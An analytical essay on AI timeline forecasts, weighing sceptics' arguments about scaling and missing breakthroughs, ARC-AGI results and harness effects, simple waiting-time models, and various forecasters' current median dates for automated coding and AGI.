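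Other sceptics made claims that are harder to test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, cited an estimate that solving a large set of language tasks by scaling alone would take over a quarter of the electricity the United States used in 2022. He also warned that some tasks, such as understanding what a speaker implies, might not improve with scale. *AI scaling myths* claimed there is "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". Developers have never relied on scale alone, so their progress doesn't refute either the electricity estimate or the claim about AGI.

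Defenders have also made their position harder to test. In late 2024, Jack Clark of Anthropic agreed that larger models were gaining less on difficult benchmarks (quoted in Willison, 2024). He argued that scaling was continuing anyway, because developers now had to count compute used after training too. The fast progress since then fits his view. But if defenders can add a new kind of compute whenever returns on the old kind fall, the claim that scaling works no longer predicts much.

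Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) make a related objection in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* They think the claim that error falls as a power of compute is testable, but that the stronger claim that new abilities emerge as error falls is not, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. Cotra's model needs something like the stronger claim, since it depends on the level of compute at which a system becomes transformative.

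### Hooker's case against scale

Sara Hooker, who wrote about the hardware lottery, has also questioned whether bigger models are better. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether passing a particular amount of compute changes the risk a model poses, as some regulations assume. She extended the argument to AI progress in general in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025).

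According to a summary by DAIR.AI Academy, a site that teaches AI, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. She sees such cases as part of a systematic trend. She credits much recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as teaching models to follow instructions, distillation and looking up documents. She also thinks scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining error. Many abilities improve irregularly with scale, and researchers often have too few models to fit a dependable curve.

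Developers of the largest systems have also moved toward smaller models. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that leading models at the end of 2024 were about a tenth the size of GPT-4, which had an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters. A forecast that extrapolated the growth in parameters from GPT-1 to GPT-4 would have greatly overestimated their size.

However, training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 times as much text as a 176-billion-parameter model uses the same training compute. Distillation also depends on a larger model that takes a lot of compute, and improvements after pretraining can now take a lot of compute too, as Beam's reinforcement learning did.

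Hooker's point about what scaling laws predict is harder to answer. A forecaster can often estimate the next model's error from its compute, but needs a separate argument about which jobs the model can do. Whitfill and colleagues supply part of that argument by relating compute to the length of software tasks that models can complete. However, their evidence comes from only two families of models, and software is a small part of the economy.

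### Sutton on language models

Many people cite Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* to justify scaling up language models, but he doubts that the models follow it. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that language models use massive computation and keep improving with more of it, at least until they run out of internet text. But they also absorb an enormous amount of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of an approach that relies on human knowledge and loses.

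In his view, a model trained to imitate text has no goal in the outside world and so no way to tell whether an action was right. An agent that learns from experience acts, observes the result and adjusts. He pointed to AlphaZero, which surpassed the Go program AlphaGo after its developers replaced human games with self-play.

Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and train it by experience. He argued that the knowledge the model has absorbed lets it succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to work, and that models trained this way had already reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computation, but has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. He agreed that starting from human knowledge isn't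 necessarily a mistake in principle, but said that in practice researchers who do so get locked into that approach and lose to those with more scalable methods.

Reflection trained Beam by the route Patel described. If Sutton's historical pattern holds, a system without the human starting point will eventually do better. No such system has yet matched language models across a wide range of tasks, and Go, his best example, has exact rules and a clear winner.

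If Sutton is right, future systems will still use vast amounts of compute, but a compute requirement estimated from language models will apply to a method that developers have abandoned. He also told Patel that the bitter lesson was an observation about seventy years of research and might not apply to the next seventy.

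## The case that conceptual breakthroughs are missing

Sutton's objection that language models imitate people instead of learning from their own actions is one of several views about what current AI lacks. If any of these views is right, developers could meet every compute requirement in Cotra's model and still not have transformative AI. The evidence comes from tests designed to expose a missing ability and from experts, who disagree about which ability is missing.

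### What the sceptics think is missing

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks AI systems are poor at adapting to problems unlike those they were trained on. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he accepts that falling computing costs drove the main breakthroughs of the 2010s, but thinks the focus on larger models led people to confuse memorised skills with intelligence. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

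Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the missing part is a world model, which would let a system predict the results of its actions. The newsletter *AGI Forecasting* recounts his comparison with a cat, which can find its way around, remember things and plan a sequence of movements. He thinks making a text-trained transformer larger won't give it this understanding of the physical world.

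Marcus has long argued that neural networks are too unreliable by themselves and should be combined with symbolic systems, which represent facts and rules explicitly. Chollet favours a similar combination. The Decoder reports that he wants to use deep learning for fast pattern recognition and symbolic reasoning for structured problems.

Other sceptics think the problem is how models learn. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made this case in November 2025 in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling", when companies could reliably improve their models by adding data and compute to one recipe. He didn't believe another hundredfold increase would transform everything, so he expected a return to an "age of research".

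Sutskever argues that models generalise much worse than people. He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and masters every standard technique. The other practises for only 100 hours, does well, and will probably have the better career. He compared models to the first student, which could explain why they do well on hard tests but make basic mistakes at work. For example, a coding model may fix one bug by introducing another, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

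Evolution may have prepared people to see and move, but mathematics and programming are too recent for that. Sutskever therefore suspects that people have a better learning algorithm. This is plausible, though people may also do mathematics by reusing older abilities, such as language and spatial reasoning.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, also expects the missing breakthrough to be a different learning algorithm. He thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple, general algorithm that nobody has yet reproduced, and that an AI using it would need far less compute than today's largest models.

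Patel emphasises learning on the job. A senior researcher can teach a junior one by showing them code and explaining how to think about a problem. To teach a model a comparable skill, developers usually have to build a special training environment and find a way to grade each attempt.

Some of these ideas are compatible with a compute-centric forecast. Sutskever expects value functions, which estimate partway through a task whether it is going well, to make reinforcement learning more efficient. But he says anything they make possible could also be done without them, "just more slowly". A forecaster can count such an idea as algorithmic progress. His point about generalisation is harder to include in a forecast, because he doesn't think more of the same training will fix the problem.

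He also raised the possibility that human neurons perform more computation than people think. In that case, models might learn poorly partly because they are too small, which would make compute central again.

### The ARC-AGI tests

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a solver sees a few examples of how coloured grids change, then has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public with no special training solved each task in ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and scores depend partly on how many actions the player takes compared with people.

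| Test | Date | System | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | – | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | August 2025 | GPT-5 | – | 9.9% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best system at launch | Standard | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
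| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The last two rows differ only in the reasoning setting and the harness, which is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

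OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much a model's score can depend on the test harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which made it work out the game again at every move. It scored 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and a condensed history.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. Other developers have had similar gains from changing the harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that its software raised Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%, though this is a vendor's account of its own product.

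In The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet argues that a general system shouldn't need special handling, because ordinary people can solve the games without it. This is a good objection to a harness that gives game-specific help, but a weaker one to a harness that only keeps the model's earlier reasoning available, since people also remember their thoughts as they play.

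### What the gains show

The results refute the idea that systems built on language models can't do well on these tests. They also contradict ARC Prize's expectation before the launch that even an AI able to finish the games might need many more actions than a person. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

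Astra also showed signs of the abilities that LeCun and Marcus consider missing. It described the games in a compact notation of objects, positions and rules, which it used to plan several moves ahead. In a harness that let it run code, it wrote maze solvers and programs to predict where guards would move. This suggests that a system based on a neural network can build and use symbolic models without developers designing them for each game. But the games are small and follow fixed rules, so these results are weak evidence about whether Astra understands the physical world.

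Chollet can reply that developers found the missing idea. The Decoder reports that he credits rapid progress since 2024 to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts to a new problem while working on it. GPT-4.5, a much larger model that didn't reason at length, did poorly on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize (2025) considered reasoning systems as important as the invention of language models, but still thought AGI needed new ideas. Researchers who disagree about whether reasoning models were a paradigm shift can still accept that pretraining alone wasn't enough for this test.

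However, this reply makes it harder to argue that missing ideas will cause a long delay. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to over 90% in 14 months, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months. Either new ideas caused these gains and arrived quickly, or existing methods and more training caused them and the low early scores weren't evidence of a missing idea. Outsiders can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

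The gains could also be partly specific to the tests. Sutskever suspects that developers design reinforcement learning tasks with popular benchmarks in mind. In February 2026, Chollet predicted that scores on ARC-AGI-3 would rise quickly once large laboratories targeted it, and expected a system to master it in about a year. The evidence for a general improvement is mixed. TNW reports that Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced, on the version of Artificial Analysis's general index in use at Astra's launch. Astra did worse than its predecessor on a set of economically weighted tasks, but scored well above earlier systems on Epoch AI's index.

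Some sceptics said what a high benchmark score would mean before the results came in, so they can't fairly be accused of changing their standards afterwards. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* described ARC-AGI-2 as a low bar and said that clearing it would show only incremental progress. ARC Prize likewise said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that mastering it wouldn't prove a system was AGI.

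The dispute over Marcus is less clear. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he estimated Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the criteria describe something closer to superintelligence, and that Marcus had helped develop a different definition of AGI. Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test still supports his concern about reliability. TNW reports that it was 51%, down from 92%.

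Scores on ARC-AGI-4, the next version of the test, would be more informative if taken before developers have had time to train for it. Alberto says in *GPT-6 Astra* that it isn't due until early 2027. A high score at launch would be evidence that the ability carries over to new kinds of problem. If scores start near zero and then rise quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, the gains could again come from developers adapting their systems to the test.

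### Sample efficiency and lasting learning

Astra's low action counts are evidence of good sample efficiency, which means learning from little experience. But action counts include only experience of the new game, not Astra's large earlier training run or the human testers' lifetime of experience.

Training still takes far more data than human learning does. Beam's training text amounts to about 8,000 lifetimes of reading, by the same comparison that put GPT-3's at a hundred. Sutskever argues that a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of this data and knows less, but understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. A developer may not care how much training data a model needed if it can then learn new tasks quickly. But sample efficiency during training matters more for skills with few recorded examples, such as running a company.

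Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after training without losing old ones. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that models can learn during a game, and that they learn much better when they remember their reasoning. The results don't show that this learning lasts. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* (2026) reports that Forrester's analysts, who call Astra an early form of AGI, acknowledge that the learning they observed took place within a single session.

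A model can keep notes between sessions, and developers can use records of its work to train a later version. It isn't clear how far notes can replace lasting changes to the model. In OpenAI's experiment, the model could hold 175,000 tokens at once, or roughly 130,000 words, which is about nine hours of reading at four words a second. Anything earlier has to be kept as a summary, and much of what an employee learns over six months may be hard to summarise.

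Sutskever thinks the usual idea of AGI is misleading because people aren't born able to do every job. He expects a superintelligence to start as something like a very capable student that learns many jobs after release. If so, a compute requirement based on one training run leaves out the compute and experience the system needs to learn those jobs.

### Missing ideas as waiting times

A forecaster can represent missing ideas by estimating how many are needed and how long each will take. Suppose transformative AI needs two breakthroughs, researchers can't start on one until they have the other, and each takes eight years on average. If each has the same chance of arriving in any year of the search for it, the probability of having both within *t* years is

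*P*(*t*) = 1 − *e*^(−*t*/8) × (1 + *t*/8)

This reaches 50% after 13.4 years. Changing the number of breakthroughs, or letting researchers look for both at once, makes a large difference.

| Breakthroughs needed | Median wait | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5.5 years | 71% |
| Two, pursued at the same time | 9.8 years | 51% |
| Two, one after the other | 13.4 years | 36% |
| Three, one after another | 21.4 years | 13% |

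Transformative AI then arrives once both the ideas and the compute are available. At recently measured growth rates, the worked example reaches its compute requirement in 2032. If the wait for two successive breakthroughs starts in late 2026, the median date for the second is 2040. That is therefore also the median date for transformative AI, and it would be the same whether enough compute arrived in 2027 or 2039.

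Most forecasters aren't certain that ideas are missing. In this example, the median moves past 2032 only if a forecaster is more than 60% confident that two successive breakthroughs are needed. At 80% confidence, the median is about 2037. Cotra assigns a 10% probability to requirements beyond every anchor, whereas a model with a waiting time assumes that the missing ideas eventually arrive.

The weak point is the eight-year average, which is only an illustration. AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024 came six years apart on average, and using that figure lowers the median wait for two breakthroughs to ten years. But the choice of these three examples is subjective and made in hindsight, and a forecast needs the waiting time for particular ideas rather than for any important idea.

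The number of breakthroughs is just as uncertain. Chollet, LeCun, Marcus, Sutskever, Byrnes and Patel describe overlapping problems, so one better learning algorithm might solve several of them. Sutskever gave Patel a range of 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person, but didn't say how he had arrived at it. The example with two successive breakthroughs puts 58% of its probability in that range.

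Expert testimony can also be hard to check. The Decoder (2025) reports that Sutskever clarified after the interview that scaling would keep producing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. Nobody can test this claim against better models until someone specifies a task that a system without the missing part couldn't do. Sutskever also has a commercial interest in the claim, since his company is built around finding a different approach, just as the largest laboratories have a commercial interest in scaling.

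### Whether more compute brings ideas sooner

Defenders of compute-centric forecasts can answer that more compute helps researchers find ideas, because it lets them run more experiments and test promising methods at larger scales. Sutskever agrees that compute was once the main constraint. He told Patel that researchers in the 1990s had some good ideas but could give only tiny demonstrations, which convinced nobody.

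He thinks the constraint is much weaker now. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and none of the experiments in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he guessed was equivalent to about two modern chips. Peter Barnett's study of the compute behind past innovations supports this view.

The Tiny Recursive Model also shows how far a small experiment can go. It has about 7 million parameters and repeatedly refines its answer, and ARC Prize chose its paper as the best of 2025. It scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2, close to the 9.9% that The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports for GPT-5. But its developer trained it only for puzzles, so the result doesn't show whether the idea would help a general system.

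Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with increasing amounts of compute, so a company with 50 promising ideas may need large experiments to find the one that matters. Sutskever answered that his company had enough compute for such experiments, partly because larger competitors spend much of theirs on serving customers and developing products. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which supports Patel's point.

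Even if compute helps only a little in finding breakthroughs, the effect on a forecast could be large. Suppose the annual chance of a breakthrough rises with total research input, which has grown about 3.1-fold a year. The table uses the powers from the earlier discussion of the parallelisation penalty.

| How the breakthrough rate grows with research input | Median wait for two successive breakthroughs |
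|---|---|
| No growth | 13.4 years |
| Power of 0.1 | 8.2 years |
| Power of 0.2 | 6.2 years |
| Power of 0.7 | 3.1 years |

But those powers come from studies of ordinary research progress, and breakthroughs may respond differently. The transformer came five years after AlexNet, and reasoning models came seven years after the transformer, although training compute grew four- to fivefold a year throughout. Three events can't establish a trend, but they don't show breakthroughs speeding up.

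Heavy investment in one method may delay others. Sutskever said scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", leaving more companies than ideas. In 2024, Chollet claimed that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). But later that year OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models that Chollet's foundation rates highly.

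## Whether the critiques imply longer or shorter timelines

Sceptics who think current AI lacks an important idea usually conclude that transformative AI will arrive later than compute-centric models predict. Yudkowsky also thinks these models leave out future ideas, but he expects transformative AI to arrive earlier than they predict. Both inferences can be valid because a model may omit things developers need as well as shortcuts they could take, so showing that it is incomplete doesn't show whether its forecast is too early or too late.

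### Requirements, routes and doubt

Suppose a compute model gives a 30% chance of transformative AI by 2035. One critic points out that developers will also need suitable data, and thinks there is a 50% chance they will have it by then. Another thinks a different method has a 20% chance of succeeding by 2035 without the compute or the data. If these events are independent, the probabilities combine as follows.

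| What the forecaster adds | Calculation | Chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 30% |
| The extra requirement | 0.3 × 0.5 | 15% |
| The second route | 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) | 44% |
| Both | 1 − (0.85 × 0.8) | 32% |
| Both, if the second route also needs the data | 0.5 × 0.44 | 22% |

Two serious criticisms can almost cancel out in their effect on timelines, as in the fourth row. The last row shows why it matters whether an obstacle blocks one route to transformative AI or all of them. A shortage of text would hold back language models but not necessarily a system that learns by acting, while a government ban on large training runs might stop both.

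Independence is also a strong assumption. If the same investors pay for compute and data, the data will usually be ready when the compute is, and the chance stays close to 30%. If general intelligence is harder to build than expected, both routes are likely to fail, and the second adds less than it does in the table.

General doubt about a model doesn't identify a missing requirement that could lengthen timelines or another route that could shorten them. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character called Humbali argues that because Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should move towards a later and more spread-out forecast. But a more spread-out forecast isn't always more modest. Yudkowsky replies with an extremely spread-out forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. It gives AGI only about a 1% chance of arriving in the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident.

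Doubt can widen a forecast, but a forecaster needs some further reason to move its median. For example, a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years gives a 7% chance of arrival by 2035 and a 93% chance by 2065. Doubling the standard deviation changes those chances to 23% and 77% but leaves the median at 2050.

### Who moves the date which way

| Forecaster | Direction | Step in the argument |
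|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Earlier | If the known route is slow, someone will find a cheaper one |
| Kokotajlo | Earlier | The compute requirement is lower than the biological anchors imply |
| Cotra | Later at first, earlier in the long run | Other requirements may not be ready soon, but other routes may appear eventually |
| Erdil | Later | Data, experiments and deployment will hold AI back, and no other route is in sight |
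| LeCun | Later | Developers still need a system that models the world |
| Marcus | Later | Neural networks alone will remain too unreliable |

Cotra corrected her own model, which she thought put too much probability on very early dates and too little on dates late in the century. The same arithmetic shows how one model can make both errors. Suppose the model gives 8% for an early year, when the other requirements have a 50% chance of being ready and a second route has a 1% chance of working. The corrected probability is 5%. For a late year, suppose the model gives 70%, the other requirements have a 95% chance of being ready and the second route has a 40% chance of working. The corrected probability is 80%.

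### The arguments for earlier dates

Yudkowsky compares AI researchers to shoppers, who buy where goods are cheapest and arrive soonest. He argues that if the known route to AGI would take until 2050, researchers would have a strong incentive to find a quicker one, though he can't say what it will be.

This argument supports an earlier date only if the known approach would have worked with about the estimated amount of compute. Karnofsky also thought it was overconfident to expect a new paradigm to dominate by 2040, since deep learning had already led the field for nearly a decade.

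Yudkowsky's dialogue also raises the objection that if he expects the next paradigm shift around 2040, and deep learning would take longer than that, AGI should arrive after 2040. He answers that a smaller improvement within deep learning could be enough, and he rejects the calculation that makes deep learning look so slow. His early expectation therefore depends on his own view of AI as well as on the shopping argument. He does move his dates slightly later, because events have tended to take longer than he guessed. This corrects for errors in a known direction, so it differs from the general doubt that Humbali recommends.

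Kokotajlo disputes much less of the model. *AI Timelines* records a 2023 discussion, moderated by Habryka, between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI. Kokotajlo called Cotra's model, as extended by Davidson, the best available. He had considered about half a dozen alternatives, including surveys of AI scientists and extrapolations of world output, and gave them little weight. But he put the compute requirement a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra did, because he trusted the comparison with the brain less and expected models to need little training on long tasks.

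Kokotajlo suggested that training might take 100 trillion short examples and at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds, or about 12 days, each. If a short example lasts one second, the short examples and the long tasks each provide 10^14 seconds of experience, for a total of 2 × 10^14. Giving all 100 trillion examples a medium horizon of 10^4 to 10^6 seconds would take 10^18 to 10^20 seconds. Kokotajlo's mixture needs 5,000 to 500,000 times less experience, which brings the forecast date forward by about seven to ten years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year.

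By 2023 Cotra largely agreed that developers would build transformative AI from language models with some further engineering. She still expected them to need larger models and more engineering than Kokotajlo did. She thought models were poor at learning from material in their prompts and too likely to fail on unusual or hostile inputs.

They also disagreed about whether transformative AI would arrive while companies could still expand training just by buying more of the available chips, or after further growth required chipmakers to expand production. Kokotajlo thought the first was more likely, while Cotra thought the second was.

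### The arguments for later dates

The three participants estimated when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median estimate was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

Erdil gave a 50% chance that, looking back in 30 years, he would think Davidson's model had captured most of what mattered. In that case, he would roughly agree with Cotra's date. Otherwise, he expected AGI to take much longer, because he saw no other clear path to it.

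His median depends heavily on the second case, as a rough calculation shows. If the framework is right, with a constant chance of arrival each year and a 13-year median, AI has an 88% chance of arriving within 40 years. For Erdil's overall chance to be 50%, the chance must be only about 12% if the framework is wrong. He recognised that a forecaster has to choose some timescale for that case, and that calling the forecast "more uncertain" doesn't supply one. Yudkowsky raised the same problem with Humbali, but here it affects a forecast of late arrival.

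Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, made a more direct argument. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten. He estimated that jobs that could be done from home pay about $20 trillion a year in wages worldwide, and asked when NVIDIA's revenue would reach that level. It would take seven to eight years if revenue kept growing exponentially at the same rate, but he expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

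He also doubted that AI could speed up its own development enough to make up for this slowdown. He argued that researchers do much more than write code, and that progress also needs data and compute for experiments. He expected AI to become slower and more expensive per task as it took on work that people do well. Computers are vastly faster than people at arithmetic, but he put their advantage at less than tenfold on long tasks that involve taking actions.

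Erdil rejects short timelines, but he supported the 20-year figure with his own compute estimate, which relies on a biological anchor. If current price trends continue, spending $10 trillion a year would by then buy data centres capable of about 10^26 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that is roughly ten times the computation of all human brains combined. He applies the comparison to running AI workers rather than to training one, but objections to equating the brain's operations with a computer's still apply.

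His 2025 median is also about 2045, whereas his 2023 median was about 2063, though the two forecasts are for similar but not identical events. In this debate, "long timelines" now includes dates earlier than the 2050 median that Cotra published in 2020.

LeCun and Marcus expect a delay because they think an essential ability is missing, so their conclusion depends on how long researchers take to find it.

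### Current forecasts and their reasons

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when AI will reach the automated coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded that METR's time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, not every 5.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

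In August the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier and added two ways of estimating them. One extrapolates an AI company's revenue. The other extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo puts this speedup at 2 and thinks an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of about 20. He expects the part above 1 to double every five months. So:

Months to an automated coder = 5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21

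That gives about May 2028. If the current speedup is only 1.04, roughly the lowest value he considers plausible, the same formula gives the spring of 2030.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for each method. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing.

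Lifland made his forecast later than the model's because data might be a bottleneck and because the model might contain unknown mistakes. The possibility of unknown mistakes wouldn't justify a later date by itself, but he made a similar adjustment in 2025, moving a model's date from December 2028 to 2030, and now thinks the later date looks more accurate. The forecasters have also come to accept part of the case against compute-centrism, calling the idea that training compute alone determines capability "increasingly fraught".

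In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), FutureSearch predicts a superhuman coder in 2031, one year earlier than in its previous forecast. It expects research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and friction with governments to slow developers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates for a more demanding event. The event requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the institute's panel must also agree that this has happened. The median expert gave the event an 80% chance of occurring before 2100.

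| Forecaster | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| FutureSearch, April 2026 | Superhuman coder | 2031 |
| Erdil, April 2025 | All remote work automated | About 2045 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

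The first and last rows are 22 years apart partly because they are for different events. A company could automate its programming while AI still did poorly in law, teaching or management. Even one person's forecasts can vary widely with the event. Erdil, for example, expected economic growth in the United States to exceed 5% a year only in about 2055–2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

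The forecasts also rest on different conditions. The AI Futures Project's August dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a regulatory pause wouldn't count against them. The expert median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. On that assumption, the panel gave a 25% chance that it arrives before 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives before 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers.

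### Whose direction has fared better

Since 2020, critics who thought Cotra's dates were too late have been more accurate than those who thought compute-based forecasts were too early. Measured growth rates and a lower compute requirement have moved these forecasts to around 2030. In the 2023 discussion, Cotra said Kokotajlo was one of a small group whose earlier views on the pace and nature of progress had been more accurate than hers. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) called the predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "frighteningly accurate".

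Short-range forecasts have also been too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra wrote that the software engineering forecasts she had made in January already felt "much too conservative". In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that the best AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

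The record doesn't uniformly favour early dates, though. Kokotajlo's 2023 median for automating remote jobs was 2027. His current median for automating programming, a narrower task, is later than that, so he now appears to think his 2023 estimate was too early. During 2025, the forecasters behind AI 2027 moved their dates later, then in 2026 they moved them earlier again. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a wider swing, in which reasoning models raised expectations that then fell during 2025.

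Commercial results have also gone from lagging expectations to exceeding them. Cotra said in 2023 that useful products had taken about two years longer than she expected. But Epoch AI's analysis of a 2025 forecasting survey found that participants had predicted $16 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, while the actual figure was $30.4 billion, about 4.8 times the level a year earlier. The slowdown in revenue growth that Erdil expected had not appeared at these companies by then.

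That survey also shows that a good short-term record is weak evidence for a forecaster's longer timelines. Participants who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 forecast the year's events about as accurately as those who expected it later. Lifland and Erdil could even agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree about timelines, because Erdil's later dates come partly from treating benchmarks as weaker evidence of whether AI can do a whole job.

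If a critic correctly predicts whether a forecast is too early or too late, that is weak evidence for the critic's reasons, because many reasons predict the same direction. Faster algorithmic progress, higher spending and a new method would each make Cotra's dates too late. Yudkowsky expected an earlier date partly because he thought researchers would switch from her route to one that needed less compute, but much of the error came from underestimating growth along her route.

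For example, suppose a critic's earlier date had a 90% chance of looking better by now if the critic's reasons were correct, and a 70% chance if they were wrong. Someone who was initially 50% confident in those reasons should now be 56% confident (0.9 / 1.6).

A critic's more specific predictions are better tests. Erdil gave only about a 10% chance that, before 2035, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. That outcome would be direct evidence against his view of bottlenecks, whether or not remote work had been automated.
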